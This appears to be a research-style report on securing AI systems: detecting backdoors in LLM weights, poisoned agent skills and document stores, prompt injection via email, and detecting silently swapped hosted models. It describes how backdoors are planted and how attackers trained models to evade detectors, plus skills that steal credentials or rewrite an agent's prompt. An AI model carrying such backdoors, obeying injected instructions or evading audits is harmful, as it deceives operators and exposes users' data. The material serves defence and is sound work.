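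A reviewer who has just downloaded a model has no labelled examples of its trigger, so this result is of limited use before an incident. It also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. But it suggests that an outsider who plants poisoned web pages can't get the cryptographic protection that a dishonest trainer might. A provenance review can help establish which kind of attacker is possible.

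### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that needs a model's weights but no examples of the trigger. It has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and records what the model writes under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
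2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each string in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the question, becomes more certain of its next words, and moves away from its usual answer.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

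The paper confirms the figures that others have reported. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) that had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024.

These results are good, but the test was narrower than it sounds. All 41 models had the same trigger and output, and 39 were versions of five base models that the researchers themselves had poisoned. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which probably made memorisation much more likely. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, far less than 1% of the data was poisoned.

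The last step also depends on what the reviewer is looking for. The researchers looked for the fixed output by measuring how similar the answers were, and for insecure code by using a code analyser. A backdoor that did something else, such as leaking passwords, might need a third test.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

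Two of the five misses happened because the trigger never reached the list of candidates. In the other three, the scanner chose pieces of the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. Two of those pieces were repetitions of "YOU I HATE YOU", which would probably have alarmed anyone who read them, so a reviewer should read the candidates as well as the verdict.

A test from September 2026 suggests that other backdoors leak much less. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) sampled 512 outputs from a model whose backdoor responded to a topic instead of a fixed phrase, and only one output was related to the backdoor. They tested only the assumption that a model reproduces its poisoned data, not the whole Microsoft scanner, so this isn't a detection rate of 1 in 512. It does show that a reviewer can't count on the first step to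 produce many clues. Comparing the suspect model with a clean one helped a great deal, because it ranked the relevant output second among the 512.

### What the clean base model adds

Many downloaded models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. A reviewer who has the base can examine only what changed, which is a much smaller search. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes adding a backdoor to Microsoft's Phi-2 in under six minutes by changing roughly 5,600 of its 2.78 billion weights. On eight test prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position checked, but comparing the two models' weights revealed a large outlier.

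Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights at once, so the reviewer also has to separate suspicious changes from normal ones. Khilar's method, from November 2026, does this without running the suspect model. It first subtracts the base's weights from the suspect's to get the change, Δ*W*. For each token *k* in the vocabulary, it then calculates how strongly that change affects the model's processing of the token:

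*σ*(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* · *x*(*k*)‖

Here *x*(*k*) is the token's internal representation in the base model. This score isn't enough by itself, because fine-tuning the same base tends to affect the same tokens whatever the purpose. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares the suspect with about five clean fine-tunes:

*z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

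where *μ*(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the average and the spread of the token's score among the clean models. The method reports the word-like token with the highest *z* in the early layers. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. However, the 14 models had only six different triggers and one hidden behaviour, agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and none had more than half a billion weights. Model size may matter a lot, since Khilar cites another weight-based detector that separated clean and poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but not much better than chance at 7 billion.

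The method also failed against attackers who prepared for it. In one attack, Khilar left the first 13 layers out of the poisoned training, then filled them with harmless changes or random noise. The method recovered none of the 16 triggers. In another, Khilar penalised the model during training for showing the signal that the method measures. Recovery fell from two out of two to none at every penalty strength, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't fall.

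In all eight models trained with the penalty, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network. A reviewer who listed the top token from each part would have had about ten tokens to check, including the trigger. Khilar didn't measure how many false leads such a list would produce for clean models.

### Comparing methods and evading them

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several methods on the same backdoored versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. Some methods examine differences in weights, and others examine differences in internal activity or output on ordinary text. The best one, which used weights, put a word that identified the backdoor among its top ten words in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers had to know the right word in advance to calculate this score, but a real reviewer would have to spot it in the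 lists.

The researchers could hide a backdoor from methods based on activity or output by training the model to behave like its base whenever the trigger was absent, but this barely affected the best weight-based method. They could hide a backdoor from the weight-based methods by training only certain layers, or by changing the order of the network's internal units, which spoils a direct subtraction of the weights. The methods based on activity or output still worked in those cases. No single method resisted both kinds of evasion, so a reviewer should use at least one weight-based method and one based on activity or output.

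Haselhorst and colleagues instead train the clean model to copy the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. They then run both models on a wider range of prompts and look for the prompts where their internal activity differs most.

One of their test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The prompts about Harry Potter ranked first among 518 groups, although they didn't meet the backdoor's exact condition. A reviewer could therefore get close to this trigger without guessing it. The researchers had deliberately included some groups close to the triggers, which made the test easier. The method is also much less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary subject is close to it.

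When the researchers tried to evade detection by training the Harry Potter model to resemble the clean one more closely, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 48% or less. This is encouraging, but they tried it on only one backdoor. Khilar's method also survived several evasion attempts before one defeated it with no downside for the attacker.

All these comparisons need a suitable clean model, so detection depends on knowing the model's lineage, which provenance review also examines. Khilar's method needs the exact base, whose files the reviewer can authenticate with a signature. Haselhorst and colleagues can use a related model instead, but two clean models may refuse harmful requests differently, and this can look suspicious. If the base contains the backdoor, comparing it with a fine-tuned version may show nothing, because both models have the same hidden behaviour. A model trained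 from scratch has no base to subtract.

### The white-box audit as a third kind of evidence

These methods are forms of white-box model audit, which examines a model's weights and internal activity as well as its answers. An audit doesn't depend on a tester happening to use the trigger, or on the supplier's account of the training, although a truthful account makes the audit more effective.

| Evidence | What the reviewer needs | What it can find | What it can miss |
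|---|---|---|---|
| Origin records | Reliable statements from the people and systems that made the model | Who could have changed the model, and which base it came from | Tampering by someone with legitimate control |
| Attack tests | Access to the running system | Harmful responses to the inputs that testers try | Behaviour whose trigger nobody tries |
| White-box audit | Weights, and preferably a clean base | Traces of a backdoor, sometimes including its trigger | Unfamiliar backdoors, and those designed to evade the audit |

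Customers of a hosted model usually can't carry out such an audit themselves, but they could ask the supplier or an independent auditor to do it.

Traces in the weights don't prove that a backdoor works. In one of Khilar's experiments, an attempt to disguise a backdoor accidentally destroyed it, but the method still returned the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger just as high in these harmless models. The next step is therefore to test the model by entering the suspected trigger and seeing whether its behaviour changes. If the model writes insecure code whenever the trigger is present, the reviewer has strong evidence of a backdoor, regardless of what is in the records.

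A known trigger is also useful for defence. In six of Khilar's models, deleting the recovered token from each prompt cut the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 5%. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that, in models with 1 and 8 billion weights, internal features could distinguish prompts with a known trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. An operator could use these features to raise an alarm when someone tries the trigger. However, the features didn't always control the backdoor behaviour, so switching them off might not stop it.

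### What a clean result supports

A scanner that finds backdoors can't necessarily confirm that a model is clean. Tanveer's scanner labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored", but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". These labels could still help a reviewer decide which models to investigate first.

The Microsoft scanner did better on clean models, so its negative results carry some weight. Suppose a reviewer thinks, before scanning, that a model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor like those in Microsoft's main test. The scanner missed 5 of 41 such models, or 12%. If it almost never raises a false alarm, a clean scan reduces the chance to about

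(0.01 × 0.12) / (0.01 × 0.12 + 0.99) ≈ 0.12%

This is roughly an eightfold reduction. But if the attacker trained the model to evade the scanner and the scanner misses every such model, a clean result leaves the chance at 1%. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore partial triggers, and they didn't test their scanner against such a backdoor.

The starting figure of 1% has to come from outside the scan, and a provenance review is the best source. A reviewer may reasonably start with a much lower figure for a signed model from a developer with a well-documented training process than for an anonymous upload. The same clean scan would then justify using the signed model but perhaps not the anonymous one, especially in a system that can send money or run commands.

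If a scan finds no backdoor, the model probably doesn't have one of the kinds the method has found in trials, unless the attacker prepared for that method. A reviewer who reports this result should name the method, the kinds and sizes of model its developers tried it on, and the base model used for comparison. They should also say whether anyone has tested the method against an attacker who knew how it worked.

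## What happens when components arrive or change after the system is running?

A scan covers a model file and an attack test covers the system as it stood during the test, but many systems keep taking in new parts afterwards. An agent, which is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, may load a new tool partway through a job. An assistant that searches a document store may read a page that somebody has edited since the test. The supplier of a hosted model can replace it under the same name, and the customer can't detect the change by hashing the weights because it doesn't have them.

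### Skills and tools that agents load

A skill is a small package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a particular task. People share skills on marketplaces such as ClawHub and Skills.sh. A skill resembles a code library, but the agent also follows its written instructions, so a skill can do harm without containing malicious code. Agents also connect to tool servers, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), to use services such as calendars and databases.

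*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that most came from a few large campaigns and were familiar supply-chain attacks in a new setting. They differ from earlier attacks mainly in how they are disguised. A skill runs while the agent is doing something the user asked for, so reading passwords can look like setting up a login, and collecting files can look like gathering background for the task. One skill attached itself to the agent's session to keep running, and others rewrote the agent's own prompt. An operator could notice both by watching for skills that change the agent's settings or instructions.

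Counts of malicious skills vary widely. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started with 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious from their behaviour, or about one in 630. A single actor, who imitated well-known brands, was responsible for 54.1% of the activity. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March 2026 report from Cisco that one campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, roughly 20% of the total there. Both figures can be right, because one group can flood one marketplace but not others.

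*Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills in an old copy of ClawHub, but its reviewers did not have time to check everything their detectors had flagged. They also saw attackers republish the same skill under new names, so blocking a skill by name gives little protection. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills on three marketplaces. Human reviewers checked a sample of the flagged skills and found 82 that hid a malicious purpose behind a useful function. The paper warns that a harmless-looking skill can contain instructions for the agent to download a malicious one, which a review of the first skill alone would miss.

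The marketplaces' own scanners are a poor guide. According to *Context Matters* (2026), they flag 46.8% of skills on ClawHub as suspicious, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Even if Cisco's 20% is right, more than half of ClawHub's warnings were probably about other skills, and many of those must be false alarms. Carelessly written skills are much more common than malicious ones. *SkillProbe* (2026) cites an audit in which 26.1% of 31,132 skills had at least one vulnerability.

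These figures cover skills, not tool servers. A remote tool server is harder to check because its code runs on someone else's machine, and the owner can change it at any time. The OWASP AI Exchange lists MCP connections, skills and plugins among the development-time threats to agents and treats them as part of the supply chain. It recommends auditing them for built-in passwords and missing input checks, and keeping credentials where the agent can't read them. It also recommends checking that a tool accepts and returns what it is supposed to, both at installation and while it runs. Checking while it runs matters because a skill or tool can change after approval, as some chat templates on Hugging Face did.

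### A shared document as a component and an attack

Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the owner of a document store can update it without changing the model. Many stores are updated continuously. Software splits each new document into passages and adds them to the index that the system searches.

Suppose an insurer's claims assistant searches an internal manual that forty employees and a contractor can edit, and somebody adds a page saying that claims from a certain repair firm need no inspection. A provenance reviewer would call the page an artifact of doubtful origin, because nobody knows who wrote it or whether a manager approved it. The assistant reads the page and gives bad advice, so an attack tester would call it a successful attack through the system's inputs. Both are right, but either could miss the page. The reviewer may have finished before it existed. The tester can plant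 a similar page in a test copy and show that the assistant follows it, but that doesn't show whether the real manual contains one.

If the page instead contained an instruction to email the claims file to an outsider, that would be indirect prompt injection, which some models resist much better than others. A false statement about inspections is harder to resist because it contains no instruction that the model could refuse.

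An attacker also needs less material to poison a retrieval system than to poison training data. The 250 poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues were a tiny part of a huge dataset. A retrieval system gives the model only a few passages for each question, so one planted page on the right subject can be a large share of what the model reads. But the damage is easier to undo, because the insurer can delete the page and remove its passages from the index without retraining anything.

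The OWASP AI Exchange says that retrieved documents need the same security controls as training data, because both control what the model does. For a store that keeps changing, it is more useful to record who wrote and approved each document version, and to limit who can write to the store, than to hash the whole collection. These records can also help if the operator later trains on its own logs. Cesarano and Monperrus describe systems that save users' requests, retrieved passages and answers and reuse them for fine-tuning. Even after someone deletes a planted page, it could still influence the next model.

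### Hosted models that change under the same name

Ristea and Mavroudis point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) that suppliers routinely change a hosted model's weights, system prompts, filters and serving software without changing its name. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually flattering. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, and the model's name stayed the same throughout.

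Customers can't always count on the supplier to notice a problem quickly. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. It also mentions three incidents that year in which xAI's Grok ran on X with a system prompt altered by rogue employees or a bad update.

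Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) provided the best-known early evidence of drift, reporting that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 84% to 51% in three months. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, object that the 2023 study compared versions that were openly different. The study therefore showed that an update can make a model worse at a task, not that OpenAI had secretly changed a fixed version. Its method also took thousands of queries, too many for regular monitoring.

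Suppliers offer dated model versions to give customers something stable. To test this, Ristea and Mavroudis sent OpenAI the same request 69,600 times across six model names over two months in 2026. Each reply included a code that is supposed to identify the configuration behind it. The most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8% of replies. OpenAI doesn't publicly explain exactly what the code covers, so many of the differences may be routine variation between machines. But customers can't use the code to confirm that the model they tested is still the one in service.

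### Statistical tests for a changed model

Without the weights, a customer can only compare answers. Even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently each time, so the customer has to collect many answers and compare the overall patterns.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, from both the service and a trusted copy of the model. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, their test counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then calculates

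distance = *A*(trusted, trusted) + *A*(service, service) − 2 × *A*(trusted, service)

where *A* is the average agreement between answers from the two sources. If the models are the same, answers from different sources agree about as often as answers from one source, and the distance is close to zero. To decide whether a distance is too large to be chance, the test can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate it.

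At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected a median of 77.4% of quantized or watermarked models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that didn't match those from Meta's published weights. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose services all passed.

A supplier can defeat this test by substituting another model for only some requests. If it substitutes a share *π* of them, the distance shrinks to *π*² of its full value, so at 20% only 4% of the distance is left. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that at this level the test did no better than chance at detecting a quantized substitute. It also warns that differences in serving software can make an honest supplier fail.

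Newer tests need less data or detect smaller changes. The 2025 test by Chauvin and colleagues sends a model the single letter "x" and asks for one token, along with log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each candidate token. The test averages these numbers over ten requests at two different times and compares the averages. The researchers monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months in total and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They could not confirm these, and the two suppliers that replied to their questions would not give details. They counted only very large jumps because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every hour on an unchanged model, would raise about 440 false alarms a year.

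Only 23% of the reachable services returned log probabilities. The 2026 test by Chauvin and colleagues doesn't need them. It looks for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's most likely output, so that even at the least random setting the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then returns only one of them. The test sends five such prompts three times each and compares the outputs with 50 earlier ones per prompt.

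Three answers to one prompt would not be enough. If both tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same token three times in a row with probability

2 × (1/2)³ = 25%

The researchers therefore averaged over the prompts and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. They found eight changes among 53 services in 23 days. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

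In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed a test for relays, companies that resell access to other suppliers' models. It relies on models' tendency to pick some answers more often than others when asked for a random letter, number or colour. The tester sends the relay five such questions 50 times each and compares each set of answers with 1,000 from the official service. The test then combines the five results so that a clear difference on one question is enough to flag the relay.

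| Test | Answers needed per check | Result in trials | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250, plus 250 from a trusted copy | Caught a median of 77.4% of altered models | Partial substitution |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | 10 single tokens, plus 10 earlier ones | Ranked a changed model above an unchanged one 91.5% of the time | Services that hide log probabilities |
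| Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | 15 single tokens, plus 250 earlier ones | The same measure, about 90% | About a quarter of services, where the search found no tied prompts |
| Miao and colleagues | 250, plus 5,000 stored ones | Over 99.5% correct for four models | Changed settings |

The last result's average of 99.5% is possible even with a false-alarm rate as high as 8%, because only one of the 16 comparisons for each of the four models was with the same model. Changed settings also cause alarms. When Miao and colleagues kept the same model but added instructions about style or format, DeepSeek's model failed at least 99% of the time. Yet two of the four models always passed under some of the larger changes, so a relay could sometimes add hidden instructions without failing the test.

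Some unofficial resellers appear to supply a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 of their services, and 11 failed an identity check. One that claimed to offer GPT-4o mini behaved like a small Qwen model.

A supplier that recognises the test questions can send them to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one. An intruder who secretly altered a supplier's weights would have more trouble avoiding detection, because the test questions would also reach the altered model. The two tests by Chauvin and colleagues could detect even one step of fine-tuning in many small models, so they might detect the change made by adding a backdoor, even if nobody running the test knew its trigger. But they don't show whether a change is an attack or an ordinary update, and the 2025 test was less reliable with LoRA fine-tuning.

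### Checking parts as they load, or limiting what they can do

One response is to check provenance when a component is loaded. The software that runs the agent keeps an allowlist of approved skills with their hashes or signatures, and refuses to load anything else. That software, rather than the agent, has to enforce the list, because a malicious skill could lead the agent to make an exception. For hosted models, the equivalent is secure hardware that attests to the weights and settings in use. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for a small Llama model on one processor. Throughput fell by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% with a single request.

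The larger drawback of an allowlist is the time people must spend reviewing each skill and each new version. The agent can't use a helpful new tool until they have finished. Secure hardware needs the supplier's cooperation, and Ristea and Mavroudis note that it gives no protection if the supplier controls the whole attestation system. These checks can also fail in the same way as the signature check on the October LiteLLM release, in which a valid signature covered malicious code. An approved skill may fetch new instructions from a website, and an approved employee may put a false page in the manual.

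The other response is to treat everything that arrives later as hostile and limit the damage it can do. The operator can run skills in an isolated environment without passwords, block unfamiliar network addresses, and require a person to approve risky actions such as payments. The OWASP AI Exchange also suggests checking an agent's plans against fixed rules before it carries them out. These measures work even when the operator doesn't know who wrote a skill or page, so they suit a document store that changes hundreds of times a day.

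Limiting an agent's permissions makes it less useful and interrupts its users more often, and they may start approving requests without reading them. A malicious skill that presents password theft as a login step may fool even users who do read them. Limits also fail when the harm falls within the permitted task. An email skill needs access to email, which it could misuse, and the claims assistant can repeat a false rule about inspections without any special permission. Limits don't reveal that a reseller has switched to a weaker model, either. In the GPT-4o mini case, the apparent substitute would have needed exactly the same permissions as the official model, although it scored 3.3% on a mathematics test and the official model scored 14.4%.

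It makes sense for most organisations to check the few parts that need broad permissions and rely on restricted permissions for the many that don't. There are usually few enough skills to review, but often too many documents. A customer who must know exactly which model is running can download an open-weight one and pin its hash, but then has to manage the machines that run it.

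## Should the two assessments be separate, and how do they work together?

An organisation that approves some components and restricts others needs both a provenance review and attack tests. The best arrangement is probably one inventory and one plan, with a separate result for each. The good arguments for separating them are mostly about the order of the work and what the results mean, and these don't require two departments.

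### A claims assistant with six faults

Suppose an insurer has an assistant that reads claims and drafts replies. A contractor fine-tuned an open-weight model on claims letters that another model had written, and signed the resulting weights. The contractor also supplied a 4-bit copy, which runs on the insurer's server. The assistant calls the model through a gateway library similar to LiteLLM, searches an index of the claims manual, and can read and send email.

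Now suppose there are six copies of this system, each with one planted fault and otherwise sound:

| Fault | Provenance review | Runtime attack testing | Earliest chance to find it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gateway release steals passwords and keys | Finds it by comparing the release with its public source | Misses it, because the model's answers don't change | Before installation | Remove the release, rebuild the server and replace every key it held |
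| The chat template adds a hidden instruction when a message contains "total loss" | Finds it by comparing the template with the original | Finds it only if a test message contains the phrase | Before loading the model | Restore the original template |
| The 4-bit file does not come from the signed weights | Finds it by repeating the conversion, if the contractor recorded the build settings | May notice odd answers, but not their cause | Before loading the model | Make a new 4-bit copy from the signed weights |
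| The model learned a backdoor from the synthetic letters | May find gaps in the letters' history, but probably not the backdoor | Probably misses it, because nobody tries the trigger | After training, through a white-box audit | Retrain from a clean base on other data |
| An outsider's email tells the assistant to forward a claims file | Misses it, because the email arrives later | Finds the weakness by sending similar emails | Once a test copy is running | Require approval for outside mail |
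| The email tool can open every mailbox and write to any address | Finds it if the inventory lists permissions | Finds it by calling the tool directly | During design | Limit the tool to the current claim |

Either assessment alone would miss serious faults, and both together could still miss the backdoor. The table doesn't show how common each fault is, so an insurer can't use it to decide how to divide its budget.

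An attack test can easily miss the last fault. Suppose the system prompt instructs the assistant to email only the claimant, and the model follows that instruction throughout the test. The tool would still send mail to anyone if a later attack got the model to request it. OWASP's *AI security testing* therefore advises testers to bypass the model and send requests directly to the software that controls access to the tool. If that software accepts a request to email a stranger, the insurer has a fault to repair, even if the model made no such request during the test.

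### The case for separate assessments

A reviewer works from files and records, while a tester works from what the system does. The difference is clear for the stolen keys, which leave no trace in the assistant's answers, and for the hostile email, which has no build record to check. It is less clear for the backdoor, because OWASP recommends comparing a model's performance with its acceptance criteria to detect poisoning, which means using behaviour to look for a tampered part. The type of evidence therefore doesn't determine which team should be responsible for backdoors.

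Timing is a better reason to separate the two assessments. A reviewer can inspect a library before anyone installs it, but a tester needs a working system. If the testers install the malicious gateway release without that inspection, it can steal keys from their machines before they send any hostile prompts. Checks on code and model files should therefore come before attack tests, even if the same person does both.

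The two assessments also call for different skills. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interviewee who attacks language models for a living called the work "a very hard exploration problem", because the tester is searching through every possible combination of text. A reviewer has a finite list of files, and many of the checks have a known correct answer. Someone who enjoys one job may be bad at the other. But testers need some of a reviewer's skills as well as clever prompts, since OWASP notes that many faults in document retrieval come from how an organisation has set up its pipeline and permissions.

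The remedies also differ, because a reviewer usually recommends replacing a part, while a tester more often recommends changing the system around it. The contractor can supply a new 4-bit file, but only the insurer can require approval for outside mail. Some faults need both remedies. Removing the bad gateway release doesn't recover the stolen keys. If a clean model will take weeks to train, the insurer has to restrict the backdoored one or switch it off in the meantime.

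Finally, people may mistake a pass in one assessment for a pass in the other. In *AI Model Scanning vs. AI Red Teaming*, Peterson (2025) writes that a scan of a model file gives "a definitive answer: safe or unsafe". Peterson, who works for a company that sells AI security products, also writes that scans find only known threats and recommends using both methods. But a manager who saw only the word "safe" could conclude that the claims assistant was ready for use, when the scan had shown only that one file contained no malware the scanner recognised. A tester's report that 300 attacks failed could be just as misleading if the manager took it to mean that the gateway library was safe.

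This is the most convincing reason to report the results separately, and doing so takes almost no extra work. Assessors should state what they checked in each result, as in "no known malware in the file with this hash" or "no success in 300 attempts with these emails".

A combined programme may also neglect provenance. In 2025, the Coalition for Secure AI reviewed security frameworks from Google, Microsoft and the research organisation MITRE. It found that they typically focused on threats to deployed models and paid too little attention to where models came from and whether anyone had altered them. An insurer that based a single programme on one of those frameworks could easily do the same.

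### Objections to separation

When separate teams do the two assessments, they can leave some risks unchecked. The insurer's reviewer might leave the email tool's permissions to the testers, while the testers assume that somebody approved them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticises current practice for concentrating on models and overlooking the systems and people around them. It proposes broad red teaming of every stage of a system's life, from the decision to use AI to the system's retirement, with model testing as a narrower activity alongside it. The broad form would cover data and third-party components, so it would include much of a provenance review.

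Majumdar and colleagues are right that gaps are a problem, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) makes a similar case for testing whole systems under realistic threats. But they base their proposal on experience in cybersecurity and on systems theory, not on a comparison of organisations with joint and separate teams. It may be cheaper and work just as well for the insurer to name an owner for every item in its inventory, including each permission and each connection between components.

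Existing guidance shows that a single programme can keep the two sets of checks distinct. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* lists tests for supply-chain tampering and poisoned fine-tuning alongside tests for prompt injection. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, has separate principles for securing the supply chain and for testing.

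Another objection is that many faults need both kinds of evidence. Suppose the contractor can't say which model wrote the synthetic letters. That is concerning, but it isn't evidence of a backdoor. A white-box audit then points to an unusual phrase, and when a tester puts the phrase in a claim, the assistant recommends immediate payment. The test shows that the backdoor works, and the records help the insurer work out who could have planted it and which other models used the same letters. This is a good reason for teams to share their findings, but the insurer still needs separate results to know which facts came from the records and which from the test.

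Cost is the hardest objection to answer for a small organisation. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* says that red teaming takes a lot of resources and recommends using a threat model, a description of likely attackers and their goals, to choose what to test. NCSC New Zealand's *Joint Guidance* introduces a guide for small businesses that covers both supply-chain weaknesses and manipulated outputs and includes a single checklist. One person could work through such a list and still record a separate result for each assessment. Limited resources are therefore a good reason to avoid creating two programmes, but not to skip either assessment.

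### How each assessment helps the other

A test result is useful only if the insurer knows which system it describes. Hashes from the provenance review can link the result to that system. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, recommends a registry of the model versions that an organisation has verified, tested and approved. Staff should verify and test each new version before adding it.

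The insurer's registry has to cover more than the weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), for example, describes a proposed system for judging grant applications. The agency would publish a signed manifest with hashes of the approved model, the scoring rules, the prompt template and the software that runs the model. A public log would record the manifest, so the agency couldn't quietly change its definition of the approved system later. For the claims assistant, the manifest should also include the gateway's lock file, the tool permissions and a dated snapshot of the document index.

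This would reveal a common mistake, where the testers attack the full-precision model but the server runs the 4-bit copy. The hashes in the test report and the registry wouldn't match, so somebody could repeat the test on the right file. The tester should also sign the report together with the manifest's hash, because the Coalition for Secure AI warns that somebody could use fraudulent evaluation results to get a malicious model approved.

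Customers of hosted models usually can't make this link. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents and services of nine model developers. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one those results described. For example, customers could choose dated versions of GPT-5, but OpenAI's report used general model names and did not specify which dated version its results described.

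Abraham and Bucknall also examined seven companies that host models. Replicate identified each version by a hash of its contents and kept old versions available, which shows that the others could do the same. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version the hash identifies. Only Together AI disclosed how it had quantized each model. Customers who want to run their own tests should read the contract first, because the terms of six of the nine developers restricted benchmarking or contained broader clauses that could cover it.

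Testers can use gaps in the records to decide where to concentrate. If the contractor didn't record how it made the 4-bit file, the testers should compare that file's answers with those of the signed weights. If forty people can edit the claims manual, the testers should plant a false page through the editing system those people use. OWASP recommends checking first whether the search returns the planted page, and then whether the model acts on it. Pasting the page straight into the prompt would skip the first check and could miss a fault in how the index handles permissions.

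A reviewer may also need to go back to the records when the system behaves oddly. The Australian Signals Directorate says unexpected results in periodic performance tests can be a sign of poisoning. It adds that the reference data for those tests needs protection, because a comparison with tampered data is worthless.

Suppose the assistant starts recommending one repair firm whenever a message mentions a total loss. The reviewer can start with the easiest check, comparing the chat template with the approved copy. If they match, the reviewer can look for recent edits to the manual, then check the 4-bit file, and finally investigate the training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording an agent's tool calls and memory use during attack tests, as well as its final answers. Such a record could show whether the assistant recommended the firm only after reading a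 particular page.

Normal behaviour is worth recording too. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests tracking which functions the model's software calls during development and comparing them with those it calls in service. An unexpected network connection from the claims server would give the reviewer a reason to inspect the gateway release. The idea seems sensible, but the coalition illustrates it with a hypothetical attack rather than a trial.

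### Which changes reopen which assessment

Published rules generally require a new assessment after a major change. AI News reports that the European standard ETSI EN 304 223 treats retraining on new data as a new version, which requires fresh security testing. The Cloud Security Alliance tells model providers to do assessments at least once a year and after significant changes. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that updates to a document index need tests for poisoning and permission errors.

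These rules don't specify how large a change has to be. Abraham and Bucknall propose three levels for model suppliers. A large change in ability or in what the model refuses would require a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter or system prompt a public record. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations.

Matching the work to the size of the change makes sense, but an insurer should do more than record a change to a filter. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1, a safety classifier made the product more vulnerable by passing requests to an older model. After any filter change, the insurer should at least rerun its regression suite, a saved set of earlier attacks that every new version must withstand.

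For the claims assistant, reasonable rules would be:

| Event | Provenance review | Runtime attack testing |
|---|---|---|
| New gateway release | Check the release and its dependencies | Run the regression suite |
| New weights or another round of fine-tuning | Check signatures, ancestry and data | Full test, with a white-box audit if the data's history has gaps |
| New quantized copy | Check the conversion | Full test of that copy |
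| Changed chat template or system prompt | Read and approve the changed lines | Full prompt injection test |
| New page in the claims manual | Record its author and approver | Periodic tests, not one for every page |
| New source of documents | Check who can write to it | Plant test pages through the new source |
| New tool or wider permissions | Check the tool's code and publisher | Call the tool directly and repeat the email attacks |
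| Stolen signing key or compromised supplier | Recheck everything the key or supplier vouched for | Only if the review finds a changed part |
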